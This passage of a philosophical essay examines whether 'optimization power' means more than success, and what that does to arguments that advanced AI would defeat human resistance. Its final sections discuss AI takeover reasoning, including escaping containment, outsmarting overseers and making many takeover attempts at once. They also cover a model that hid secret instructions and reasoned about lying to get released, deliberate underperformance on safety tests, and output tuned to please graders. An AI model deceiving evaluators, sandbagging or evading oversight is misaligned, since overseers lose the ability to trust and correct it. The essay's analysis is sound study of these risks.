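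Morriss also distinguished *ability*, which is what people could do under suitable conditions, from *ableness*, which is what they can do in their actual conditions. A brilliant peasant may have the ability to govern a country but not the ableness. In defending the king, Armstrong defends measuring ableness, while the reader who wanted a concept independent of the environment was asking for ability. Results measure neither unless the system is doing as well as it can. Armstrong's explanation of the formula tends to assume that it is, since it refers to the best state a system could manage.

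One way to measure unused power is to count resources, such as the king's soldiers and gold. Morriss called this the vehicle fallacy. Dowding argues that it is not a fallacy if one measures resources relative to what other people have. Gold gives the king less power if his rivals have just as much.

Lukes and Haglund object to the way Barry and Dowding separate power from luck. Dowding argued that capitalists are "systematically lucky", because elected governments avoid harming business even when no business lobbies them. He thought one could test whether capitalists are also powerful by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain governments simply by doing business as usual, and that the powerful can influence what other people want, for example through the media, so a challenge may never come. They also argue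 that what looks like luck today may result from political choices that gave some people more power in the past.

In the voting example, if Vera's two colleagues always agree with her, the calculation attributes her success to luck. This is strange if they agree because she spent last month persuading them. The result follows from taking their votes as given, regardless of what caused them. One could extend the calculation to include the month of persuasion, but then one would have to ask why her colleagues found her persuasive, and there is no obvious place to stop.

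### What a voting rule supplies

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) state in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* that measuring success or decisiveness requires both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour. The rule determines whether a proposal passes under each possible combination of votes, and the behaviour is represented by the probability of each combination.

Outside voting, we rarely know which combinations of actions and circumstances lead to success, or how probable each combination is. Nobody has a table that shows whether a traveller in the desert gets a taco for every combination of the traveller's actions, the nearest shopkeeper's actions and the weather. Voting also has clearly separate participants, each with only two options. In a secret ballot, we can change Vera's vote and leave the others as they are, but a king's subjects react to what he does, so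 we cannot change his decision without changing theirs.

Chess is an intermediate case. Its rules are complete, and a different player can take Mr. G's place against the same opponent, but nobody knows the probability of every move. Researchers who build a small artificial world can go further, which let Everitt and colleagues compare a model's towers with random ones and with the best its abilities allowed. For the traveller, we would first have to decide whether the car, the phone and the cool box of food count as part of the optimizer or part of its environment.

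## Whether optimization power says more than that the system succeeded

Suppose someone explains Kasparov's win over Mr. G by saying that Kasparov is the more powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky's formula measures power by how unlikely it is that chance would produce a result at least as good as the one reached. If the win is the only evidence of Kasparov's power, the explanation only restates that he won and that a win is unlikely by chance. It doesn't show how he won or whether he would win again.

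Opponents of Darwin have long made the same charge against the theory of natural selection, and philosophers of biology have worked on a reply for decades.

### The survival of the fittest

Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory in 1864 as the claim that the fittest survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that biologists have often invited the objection that no observation could refute this claim, because they defined fitness as the rate of reproduction. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving gametes (eggs or sperm) to the next generation. The theory then seems to claim only that organisms with more offspring have more offspring.

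Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, answered that fitness is a propensity to leave offspring, not the number an organism actually leaves. A vase can be fragile even if nobody drops it, and an organism can be fit even if it dies in a flood before leaving any offspring. Grant Ramsey's *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, forthcoming in The Journal of Philosophy, gives a numerical example. If a wildebeest has a 30 per cent chance of no offspring, 20 per cent of one, 30 per cent of two and 20 per cent of three, its fitness is the expected number, 1.4, whatever happens to it later. Identical twins who grow up in the same surroundings are then equally fit even if one has many children and the other has none.

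The same reply can be given for optimization power. Yudkowsky's formula scores the outcome reached, so it resembles a count of offspring. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses an average over everything that might follow an action, which resembles the wildebeest's 1.4. Flint also defines optimizing systems by a tendency. If power is a propensity, "Kasparov won because he was the more powerful optimizer" is no longer empty, because he could have been just as powerful and lost.

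### What a propensity explains

Most philosophers of biology accept some version of this reply, but it has several standing criticisms, and most of them carry over.

Byerly (1986), in *Fitness As a Function*, objected that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why sugar dissolves, and that "at best it points to an explanation". The explanation is the molecular structure of the sugar and the temperature of the water. Similarly, a type's rate of increase depends on its traits and its environment, such as a moth's colour and the places where it rests, and a general "propensity to reproduce" adds nothing to the explanation. Alexander Rosenberg made a related objection, reported in Cooper's *Fitness and Explanation*, that the propensity interpretation does not make explanations by natural selection legitimate.

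The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends propensities by arguing that "magnetic" and "fragile" are useful in explanations even though their definitions mention their effects. That seems right, but these explanations give little information. If a vase broke because it was fragile, a light knock was enough, so we need not look for a hammer. Likewise, if Kasparov won because he was stronger, Mr. G need not have been ill. To learn more, we have to ask how far ahead Kasparov looks and which positions he remembers, which leads to the separate-factors view or the internal-process view.

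A general law connecting power with success adds little either. Robert Brandon, who proposed a propensity account before Mills and Beatty, stated the principle that better adapted organisms will probably reproduce more. By "better adapted" he meant having a higher expected number of offspring, and Byerly notes that Brandon admitted the principle had no biological content of its own. The principle is an application of probability theory, and the rule that more optimizing power makes a Boltzmann optimizer more likely to win is true for the same sort of reason.

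It is also unclear which propensity to measure. Suppose that every plant of type A has two offspring in each generation, while type B plants either all have one or all have three, with equal probability. Both types average two. After ten generations, a single A plant has 1,024 descendants, but a B plant with five generations of each kind has only 243. Brandon therefore subtracted some function of the variance from the expected number of offspring. He didn't specify the function because it would differ from case to case. Critics objected that he had only given a way to construct definitions.

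Ramsey thinks the comparison was unfair. When a population multiplies, the appropriate average is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. It is 2 for type A and about 1.7 for type B. A type that has one offspring or four also has a geometric mean of 2, and five generations of each outcome bring it to 1,024 as well. If Ramsey is right, variance never mattered, but choosing an average still requires knowing how the results combine. Optimization has no agreed average, and the choice can reverse a comparison between two optimizers, as an example below shows.

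A more radical group, the statisticalists, holds that fitness causes nothing and only summarizes evolutionary outcomes. One of their arguments is that the spread of a trait can depend on population size, which is not a property of any organism. Ramsey answers with the example of a glass tumbler in a very rare shade of chartreuse. Breaking it may greatly increase the share of the world's glass shards that are that colour. The size of the increase depends on shards in places such as Paris and Mumbai, but the tumbler's fragility doesn't depend on them.

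The statisticalists' argument applies to Yudkowsky's bits. The Go player's win counts for far fewer bits when Shin Jinseo is standing by, even though the player thinks the same way whether or not Shin is there. The number of bits therefore cannot be what makes the player win. But Ramsey's answer also applies. The player's skill can still cause the win, even though the comparison with a baseline does not.

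Success counts also raise a problem of evidence. Suppose past counts suggest that two types leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, and the next generation shows 5 to 5. Either the difference was due to chance, or the 7 to 3 ratio was wrong. If the only evidence of fitness is earlier counts, those may also have been due to chance, and the same doubt applies to any counts before them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that biologists need some independent way to judge how well an organism's traits meet the demands of its environment, even though nobody can list those demands or add them up. The regress is less worrying with thousands of offspring, because chance rarely produces such a lopsided ratio in large numbers. It is a serious problem for a machine with a short record, and separate tests of the machine's abilities, like the height-estimation test in the block experiment, are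 one way to address it.

### Six conditions that leave only expected utility

The suspicion that power is success under another name has a mathematical counterpart. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had looked for a unit that would do for optimization what Claude Shannon's bits did for information. Its sequel, from August 2023, contains the proof, mentioned earlier in connection with lotteries, that a measure meeting certain conditions can only be expected value on a fixed scale. Let $p$ be the baseline distribution, $q$ the distribution of outcomes that the optimizer brings about, and $u$ the utility of each outcome. The full list of conditions is:

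1. Small changes in $p$, $q$ or $u$ change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility does not change it either.
4. The score is zero if $q$ has the same expected utility as $p$.
5. A higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
6. If $q$ is a lottery between two other distributions, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

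The second and third conditions reflect that utilities, like temperatures, have no natural unit or zero point. The sixth allows each outcome to have its own score, as in Shannon's theory.

Together the conditions leave very little choice in how to score outcomes. Take three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A lottery that gives the best outcome three times in four, and otherwise the worst, has an expected utility of 3, the same as the middle outcome for certain. By the fifth condition, a lottery with slightly better odds must score higher than the middle outcome and one with slightly worse odds must score lower, so the original lottery must score the same as the middle outcome. By the sixth condition, the lottery's score is three-quarters of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best outcome's. The middle outcome's score is therefore also three-quarters of the way up, just as its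 utility is three-quarters of the way from 0 to 4.

The same argument works for any number of outcomes. The scores are the utilities with a new unit and a new zero point, and the fourth condition puts the zero at the baseline average:

$$\mathrm{OP}=c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_q[u]-\mathbb{E}_p[u]\big).$$

The positive number $c$ may depend on the baseline and the utilities, but not on what the optimizer did. For example, one can divide by the gap between the best and worst utilities, except when all utilities are equal, in which case the conditions contradict each other. The sequel leaves open whether a subtler choice of $c$ might be interesting, but treats the result as moderately strong evidence against it. A measure of this kind captures only how much better things turned out than expected.

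### How Yudkowsky's bits escape

Yudkowsky's measure avoids this result because it uses only the ranking of outcomes, but this also makes it break the first, fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose each of the three outcomes has a baseline probability of one third. Two of them are at least as good as the middle one, so a system that always reaches the middle outcome scores $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.58 bits. Another system reaches the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time. The best outcome scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and the worst scores zero, so the average is 0.79 bits. The second system gets the higher score, but its expected utility is 2, which is lower than both the first system's 3 and the baseline's 2.33.

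The score can also change abruptly. If the worst outcome improves from 0 to 2.99, the first system still scores 0.58 bits. If that outcome reaches 3, all three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, and the score drops to zero.

One reader of the sequel doubted that the score should follow expected utility. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery. The job may well pay more, but the robbery is harder to pull off, and on this view optimization power should measure how hard a result is to achieve, not how desirable it is. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a usefulness score that meets all six conditions measures only how well the system got what it wanted, which a difficulty score doesn't measure.

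Garrabrant's measure, the smallest shift in the baseline that would have done as well, drops only the sixth condition. As a formula, it is

$$\mathrm{OP}=\min_{p'}\;\sum_x p'(x)\log_2\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\quad\text{where}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p'}[u]\geq\mathbb{E}_q[u].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the substitute $p'$ from the baseline. Always reaching the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3, with a divergence of 1.58 bits. Probabilities of 16, 36 and 48 per cent for the worst, middle and best outcomes give the same expected utility with a divergence of only 0.12 bits. A Boltzmann optimizer would produce these probabilities. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest divergence that would bring expected utility back to the baseline's level.

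| | Middle outcome every time | Best or worst, half the time each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Gain over the baseline, divided by the utility gap | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The sequel reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence. The middle outcome would then score 0.14 bits, but always reaching the best outcome would score infinity instead of 1.58 bits.

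Without the sixth condition, a coin toss between the middle outcome and the best one can score 0.44 bits, although the two outcomes scored separately average 0.85 bits. But the score always rises with expected utility, so it ranks any two systems with the same baseline and goal as expected utility would. It can add information only about how far a system had to shift the odds, for example when the systems face different problems.

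### Goals that shorten the description

All these measures take the goal as given. An observer who also has to work out the goal could count whatever the system does as its goal, as with the brick. One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ball that rolls down a hill and ends in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. One could turn these frequencies into a utility function, but the participant admitted that measuring the ball's optimization power against it would be circular.

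In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky tests this by asking whether saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is lets an observer describe events more briefly, even after counting the length of that statement. Otherwise there is no benefit in treating the system as an optimizer.

Suppose a machine presses one of eight buttons, and each button delivers a different prize. Before every round someone rewires the buttons at random, and the observer can see the wiring. In 20 rounds, the machine gets a diamond 18 times. Without any hypothesis, recording which button it pressed takes 3 bits per round, or 60 bits in total. If the observer assumes that the machine wants the diamond and succeeds nine times in ten, an efficient code uses 0.15 bits for each success and 6.1 bits for each failure, or about 15 bits in total. The assumption saves 45 bits, and stating it takes far fewer, since naming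 one prize out of eight takes 3 bits. Yudkowsky calls the net saving an "epistemic profit".

An observer could instead suppose that the machine's goal was to press button 3 in the first round, button 5 in the second, and so on. This goal fits perfectly, but it takes 60 bits to state and saves nothing. After a single round, even the diamond is a poor hypothesis, because it saves less than 3 bits.

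The saving is 2.25 bits per round. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give the machine the same score for having the diamond as its goal, but it does not subtract anything for the length of the goal.

Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description of the system that leaves out goals. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to say that it wants to. The same would be true of the machine if the diamond were always behind button 7, because "it nearly always presses 7" would describe it just as well.

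### Simple goals that take work

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a stricter test. It compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it. Kosoy's measure of complexity includes the length of the shortest program as well as the time and memory needed to produce and run it. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if one can find a goal and a set of beliefs such that every policy that does as well, by that goal and those beliefs, satisfies

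$$C(\text{policy})\;\geq\; C(\text{goal})+C(\text{beliefs})+g.$$

For the beliefs, $C$ is how far they depart from a standard starting point that favours simple worlds. The rules of chess and the aim of winning are easy to write down, but every policy that wins as often as Kasparov is presumably far more complex, so $g$ is large. The computation needed to run a policy matters here, because a very short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game. If only length counted, chess would require almost no intelligence.

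One participant in the discussion thought that the definition must fail, because very little extra code can turn any policy into a goal that rewards exactly what the policy does. Kosoy replied that such a goal is about as complex as the policy, so it gives a $g$ of about zero. A policy counts as intelligent only if a goal much simpler than the policy also explains it.

The button machine passes Yudkowsky's test but does badly on Kosoy's because, once the wiring is visible, pressing the button for the diamond is hardly more complex than the goal of getting the diamond. Kosoy's test comes closer to the intuition that a powerful optimizer does something difficult.

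The definition still requires success, since the policy has to do well by the goal. Kosoy notes that if the goal and beliefs are fixed, $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies in place of outcomes and a baseline that makes complex policies improbable. But the policy only has to do well according to the beliefs, so someone like Alice, who destroys paintings because of a hoax, need not count as a failure. The definition penalizes attributing strange beliefs, such as claiming that a person who burns paintings believes that ashes turn into paintings. It is less clear whether this settles what an agent wants. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, but later thought that the formal version of the conjecture was false as stated.

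### An observer who can compute every step

If optimization is defined by shorter descriptions or surprising results, it may seem to depend on ignorance. A critic of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer!" The critic thought it would be odd to define an atom by how well the hypothesis that an atom is present predicts the world. One reply was that Yudkowsky's formula measures how much optimization takes place but does not define it, just as length measures an object but does not define what an object is. On this account, optimization itself is a system's movement up an ordering of states.

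Another reply used the example of a robot that tidies rooms. If its owner thinks the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. The score stays the same even if the owner knows exactly what the robot will do. It rises if the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot.

The critic's side answered that someone with complete information knows that the robot tidies the room, so things could not have gone any other way. The robot's defender then suggested a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room twice, with and without the robot. This removes the observer's ignorance, but in a single room where everything is determined, the baseline probability of tidiness is either 0 or 1, so the score is either infinite or zero. A score of 11 bits requires many rooms, of which about 1 in 2,048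 becomes tidy without the robot. The score then describes the robot's effect on that collection of rooms, regardless of what any observer knows.

The compression test is harder to defend when the observer is all-knowing. Someone with a full plan of the button machine could compute every press without referring to the diamond. Yudkowsky accepts this. But there are 40,320 ways to wire eight buttons to eight prizes, and the plan gives the result for one wiring at a time. An observer who worked through them all would find that the machine gets the diamond in about nine-tenths of them, if its record is typical. That pattern holds even if the observer can explain each case mechanically, and a description of only the separate steps would leave it out.

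### Success in cases not yet seen

Chess ratings are calculated only from past results, but they are not circular, because the gap between two players' ratings also forecasts their future games, and the forecast can be wrong. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in every eleven games between them. That may not happen if the player's form collapses or the opponent's style is awkward for them. A rating therefore implies that whatever won the player's past games will also work against other opponents.

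Optimization power is likewise informative when an observer calculates it from some outcomes and uses it to predict others. Kasparov's power can't explain the result of his game against Mr. G if it is calculated from that game, but if it is calculated from earlier games, it supports a prediction that Mr. G could have refuted by winning. Similarly, the button machine's first 20 rounds are evidence about wirings that nobody has tried. The theorems on world models prove that success at a wide enough range of goals can even reveal what an agent knows about its environment.

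One can also measure optimization power by something other than the success it is meant to explain. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes to rate agents by their tendency to get things that are useful for almost any goal, such as energy, and only then to ask what else they want. This avoids giving a machine that makes paperclips a low rating because it makes few staples. However, an agent that wants to die as fast as possible would score badly no matter how well it achieved this, and so would a very impatient agent. But an observer who has seen an agent gather energy efficiently can predict that it will also be good at making paperclips, and can test that prediction by counting the paperclips it makes.

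Such a prediction is more reliable the more closely the new cases resemble the old ones. Kasparov's results against grandmasters are good evidence of how he will do in his next game against a grandmaster, weaker evidence of how he would do at ten seconds a move, and very little evidence of how well he would play bridge.

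## What this does to arguments that powerful AI will get what it aims at

Some arguments about advanced AI predict that a machine will achieve its goals even when people try to stop it, a situation unlike any seen so far. The reasoning is that future AI will be a powerful optimizer, powerful optimizers hit their targets, and the AI's target will not be ours, so the world will end up in a state we do not want. How much evidence each step needs depends on what "optimizer" means.

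### The machine superoptimizer

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, come close to this outline. Set out in steps, and mostly in their words, the argument is:

1. A self-improving AI could become vastly more powerful than humans, a "machine superoptimizer".
2. A machine superoptimizer is "very capable of achieving its goals" in a wide variety of environments, so we would not be able to stop it.
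3. Its goals may well differ from ours, because human values are complex and difficult to specify.
4. If they do differ, the result could be disastrous for humans.

The paper presents the first step as something many researchers have argued, and is mostly about the third. The second follows from its definition of optimization power as optimal goal fulfilment in a wide variety of environments. A superoptimizer whose goal is to make paperclips will be very good at making them, and no experiment could show otherwise, because a machine that was bad at it would not be a superoptimizer.

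Muehlhauser and Helm had a good reason for choosing this definition. People tend to associate intelligence with other good qualities, and they wanted a word without such associations. One AI researcher, for example, had suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, partly because criminality in humans is correlated with low IQ. Including success in the definition does no harm for that purpose, since being good at hitting a target does not imply that the target is decent.

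In a 2013 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher rewrote their reasoning as a formal argument. His first premise is that doom is likely if some entity is vastly more powerful than us and has goals that contradict ours. He calls this "relatively uncontroversial", and it is, because he counts being better able to achieve one's goals as part of being more powerful. The next premise, which he considers controversial, is that any superintelligent AI is likely to be that powerful. Some people think developers could confine such an AI to a "box", where it could answer questions but not act on the world.

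An article from Santa Clara University includes even more in the definition, suggesting that a superintelligent machine "would by definition be able to outsmart" the people looking after it. If so, nobody can dispute that a superintelligent machine would escape, but one can still doubt whether a given machine is superintelligent until it has outsmarted someone.

### What the first step then has to include

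If powerful optimizers succeed by definition, any uncertainty about whether a future AI will succeed is also uncertainty about whether it will be a powerful optimizer. Anyone who says it will be one is therefore claiming that it would succeed even against opposition and in settings where nobody has tested it.

In the chess example, a Boltzmann optimizer with an optimizing power of 20 raised a one-in-a-million chance of winning to 99.8 per cent. If opponents prepare so well that the starting chance is only one in a billion, the same power raises it to 33 per cent. A machine with enough power for one contest may therefore not have enough for another.

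On Flint's definition, the first step of the argument would have to be that the present state of the world, including everyone who might resist, lies in the basin of attraction of the AI's target, and this is almost the conclusion.

Yudkowsky has criticized other people for expecting too much from a definition. One researcher had defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program, measured by the length of the shortest code that produces it. Under this definition, self-improvement is provably very slow, growing only with the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky replied that the proof is irrelevant to real machines unless inventing powerful technology requires this sort of self-improvement, which he thought was plainly false. Likewise, the claim that powerful optimizers hit their targets applies to a real machine only if separate evidence shows that the machine is a powerful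 optimizer.

### Optimizers that search

If an optimizer is instead a system that searches internally for high-scoring plans, the first step, that powerful AI will be an optimizer, is much easier to support. Chess programs already search this way, and developers have obvious reasons to build systems that plan. But the second step, that an optimizer will get what it aims at, now needs evidence, because a system can search badly, search with a false picture of the world, or find an excellent plan that it has no means of carrying out.

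Someone could make both steps look easy by equivocating, using the search definition in the first and the success-based definition in the second. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that Mr. G beat Kasparov, since he was an optimizer in the sense that he searched for good moves, and optimizers, in the success-based sense, hit their targets.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge about the word "intelligence" in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. They argue that one premise, that humans would lose control of a superintelligent AI, requires a notion of general intelligence. The other premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, requires only instrumental intelligence, roughly the ability to find means to given ends. The argument is invalid if the premises use different notions, and Müller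 and Cannon think that at least one premise is false if both use the same notion. They add that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

Muehlhauser and Helm can avoid the charge of invalidity by using the instrumental sense throughout. A superoptimizer is very good at achieving whatever goals it has, and the argument doesn't require it to be wise or to reflect on those goals. But Muehlhauser and Helm then need evidence that instrumental ability can grow until people cannot resist it. Müller and Cannon's objection shows that this step needs defending, but it doesn't refute the argument.

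Another way to avoid equivocation is to make success a separate premise. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, sets out a version of the argument with three claims that each need their own support: superhuman AI systems will have goals, the goals will be bad enough to cause extinction, and the systems will probably achieve them. AI Impacts also notes that whether the argument works is a quantitative question. By contrast, *Runaway optimizers in mind space* has a premise that the most advanced AIs will probably be "capable optimizers", which covers both having an aim and being good at pursuing it.

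### From past success to future success

Defenders of the argument can best reply that the definition only names a kind of system, and that the growing range of tasks at which AI succeeds is the evidence that developers are building such systems.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines goal-oriented behaviour by results, as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. It also gives a theory of how a system gets such results. Long projects keep running into unexpected obstacles, so a system that completes them needs the ability to anticipate and get around obstacles, and a disposition to keep going. Companies want AI that can complete long projects, so the paper argues that training will tend to produce both the ability and the disposition, and that a system with both would also try to get around people who stood in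 its way.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* similarly counts a system as having goals if its outputs "competently steer the world" towards particular states.

This argument doesn't equivocate, because MIRI infers something about a system's internals from its success, then uses that to predict success in new situations. The theorems on world models support the first inference to some extent, since success at enough varied goals shows that a system has an accurate model of its environment. They do not show that the system would keep going when people tried to stop it. MIRI's evidence for persistence includes OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did more long-term planning than earlier language models and, according to MIRI, acted more tenaciously.

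The definition can make this theory look better supported than it is. MIRI remarks that people who think ChatGPT isn't very goal-oriented also tend to think it's bad at long tasks, and may not see the connection. But if being goal-oriented means bringing about long-term outcomes, these are nearly the same observation. The connection is interesting only if researchers can measure persistence without counting completed tasks, as Everitt and colleagues tried to do using block towers.

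MIRI predicts how quickly AI will master the skills it still lacks by induction from those it has. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI thinks it would be "incredibly strange" if this pattern held for every skill that AI has mastered but not for the rest, such as original science and engineering. The skills AI mastered first are not a random sample, which weakens this induction. If AI masters the tasks that suit it best first, its record on them will overstate how quickly it will master the others.

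The argument also relies heavily on a comparison with the chess engine Stockfish. According to MIRI, AI that automates all key aspects of human intelligence will be as "ruthlessly effective" in the real world as Stockfish is in chess. MIRI adds that people would find it harder to defend themselves in the real world than on a chessboard, because an attacker has so many more options. That may be right, but people have more options too, which makes it harder for the attacker to predict what they will do. An AI in the real world may also lack advantages that Stockfish has in chess, where it has the complete rules and the position of every piece, and nobody can remove it from the game for playing too well.

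Thinking faster does not guarantee success either. MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, but accepts that experiments would keep them from inventing things ten thousand times faster. A very fast mind could reduce the delay by planning each test carefully, as the designers of space probes do. The gain from faster thinking depends on how much of a project's time is spent thinking. If AI makes thinking a hundred times faster, a project that spends half its time on thinking goes about twice as fast, and one that spends 90 per cent goes about nine times as fast.

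This matters for the first step because Muehlhauser and Helm expect the AI to become powerful by improving itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the returns on self-improvement as an open question and compares the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron and dies out if it leads to fewer. An AI that gets only a little better for each large investment of thought would likewise soon stop improving. Yudkowsky argues against this outcome, partly because human ancestors made large mental gains without exponentially more evolution, but he does not claim that a definition of intelligence settles the question.

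### Success that a computer can check

By late 2026, defenders of the argument could point to achievements much more impressive than winning at Go. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result included a machine-checked proof and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, another AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of its two namesakes, wrote that a proof checker had certified the proof and human experts had understood it.

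These results count against any claim that AI succeeds only at problems people already know how to solve. They also came from different areas, although both are in theoretical computer science. But proving a theorem differs from steering the world because the goal is exact, a computer can check whether a proof meets it, and no opponent changes the problem in the meantime.

Failed attempts at a proof also have few consequences. Suppose a system makes a hundred independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 per cent. Now suppose that after each failure there is an even chance that someone notices and shuts the system down. Each attempt it makes is still as likely to succeed, but its chance of ever succeeding is at most about 9.5 per cent, however many attempts it plans.

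MIRI argues that a superintelligence could make many takeover attempts at once, and that only one has to work. Doing so would prevent people from stopping the rest after the first failure. But the attempts would have to be fairly independent for their number to help much, because a hundred plans based on the same mistake about human institutions might all fail together.

### Work that nobody can check so easily

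Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think most evaluations of progress towards automating that research use tasks where success is easy to verify.

Some of their evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers about AI, along with six days, computing power and a budget for using AI models. The two original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The main runs used Claude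 Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra as an additional check.

The agents could read the literature, set up computers and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they had trouble deciding what was worth doing. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing direction.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and that reviewers may prefer their own approach. Some of the team are also well-known sceptics about explosive AI progress, although they recruited collaborators with other views. Developers have since released stronger models.

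A test of newer systems at Carnegie Mellon University had a similar result. According to Inc. Russia, researchers gave nine systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also did best among the contestants, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

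Running a company is closer to the kind of task the argument is about, because it involves rivals and a changing world. In CEO-Bench, a simulation, AI agents start with a million dollars and manage a software company for 500 simulated days. They cannot see how satisfied customers are, and the effects of a bad decision may take weeks to appear. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt and that a simple set of rules with no AI did better than nearly all of them. These results are from June 2026, before the current models.

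### How far success carries over

These results show that AI is better at some things than others, but they don't directly measure how well success at one task predicts success at another. To study that, researchers would use a system's record in some domains to forecast how it will do in a new one, then compare the forecast with the result.

Such a forecast failed for an older medical tool. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It was a narrow prediction tool, so this is weak evidence about today's general models, but it does show that success can fail to carry over to a new setting even when the task stays the same.

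TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more recent figures, which come from OpenAI and cover its own research agents. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models, so someone who knew only the first figure would badly overestimate the second. But success rates have also risen quickly. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that takes four to eight.

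In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the same unevenness within a single model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. If the target is a high grade, producing such output counts as success even when the user gets something they did not ask for.

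The evidence supports a weaker first step than the argument needs. AI is becoming a powerful optimizer for a growing range of targets, especially those that a computer can check. None of the evidence shows that this power extends to long projects in the open world against people who resist, and several of the tests suggest that in mid-2026 it did not. Success rates have risen rapidly, so this limit may not last.

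A system might not need to be good at everything, either. Some dangerous tasks are easy to check. An attempt to break into a computer either works or it doesn't, and an attacker can often practise on a copy. An AI that was poor at running a company could still be very good at some tasks that would help it gain power. The chasm alone therefore doesn't refute the argument. Critics would also have to show that gaining control over people requires the open-ended skills that AI lacks.

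### What failure in a test rules out

Success-based definitions can also make AI look safer than it is. Suppose a model tries to deceive its evaluators so clumsily that they notice at once. On these definitions it is a poor optimizer for deception, and someone might conclude that it has no tendency to deceive. That conclusion makes the same equivocation in reverse, because it treats a lack of success as a lack of aim.

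MIRI warns that some observers mistakenly dismiss a dangerous kind of behaviour because the first systems to attempt it will usually be bad at it. Its example is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model kept the instructions secret during evaluations and reasoned, though incompetently, about when lying would make its release more likely. In the formula of Everitt and colleagues, such a model could have a high score for aim but very little ability. A later version with the same aim and more ability would deceive people more successfully.

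A model with misaligned goals might also fail a safety test on purpose, or behave well in one, because this serves those goals, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out. If the model failed on purpose, a low score for dangerous ability would mean that it had succeeded in seeming harmless.

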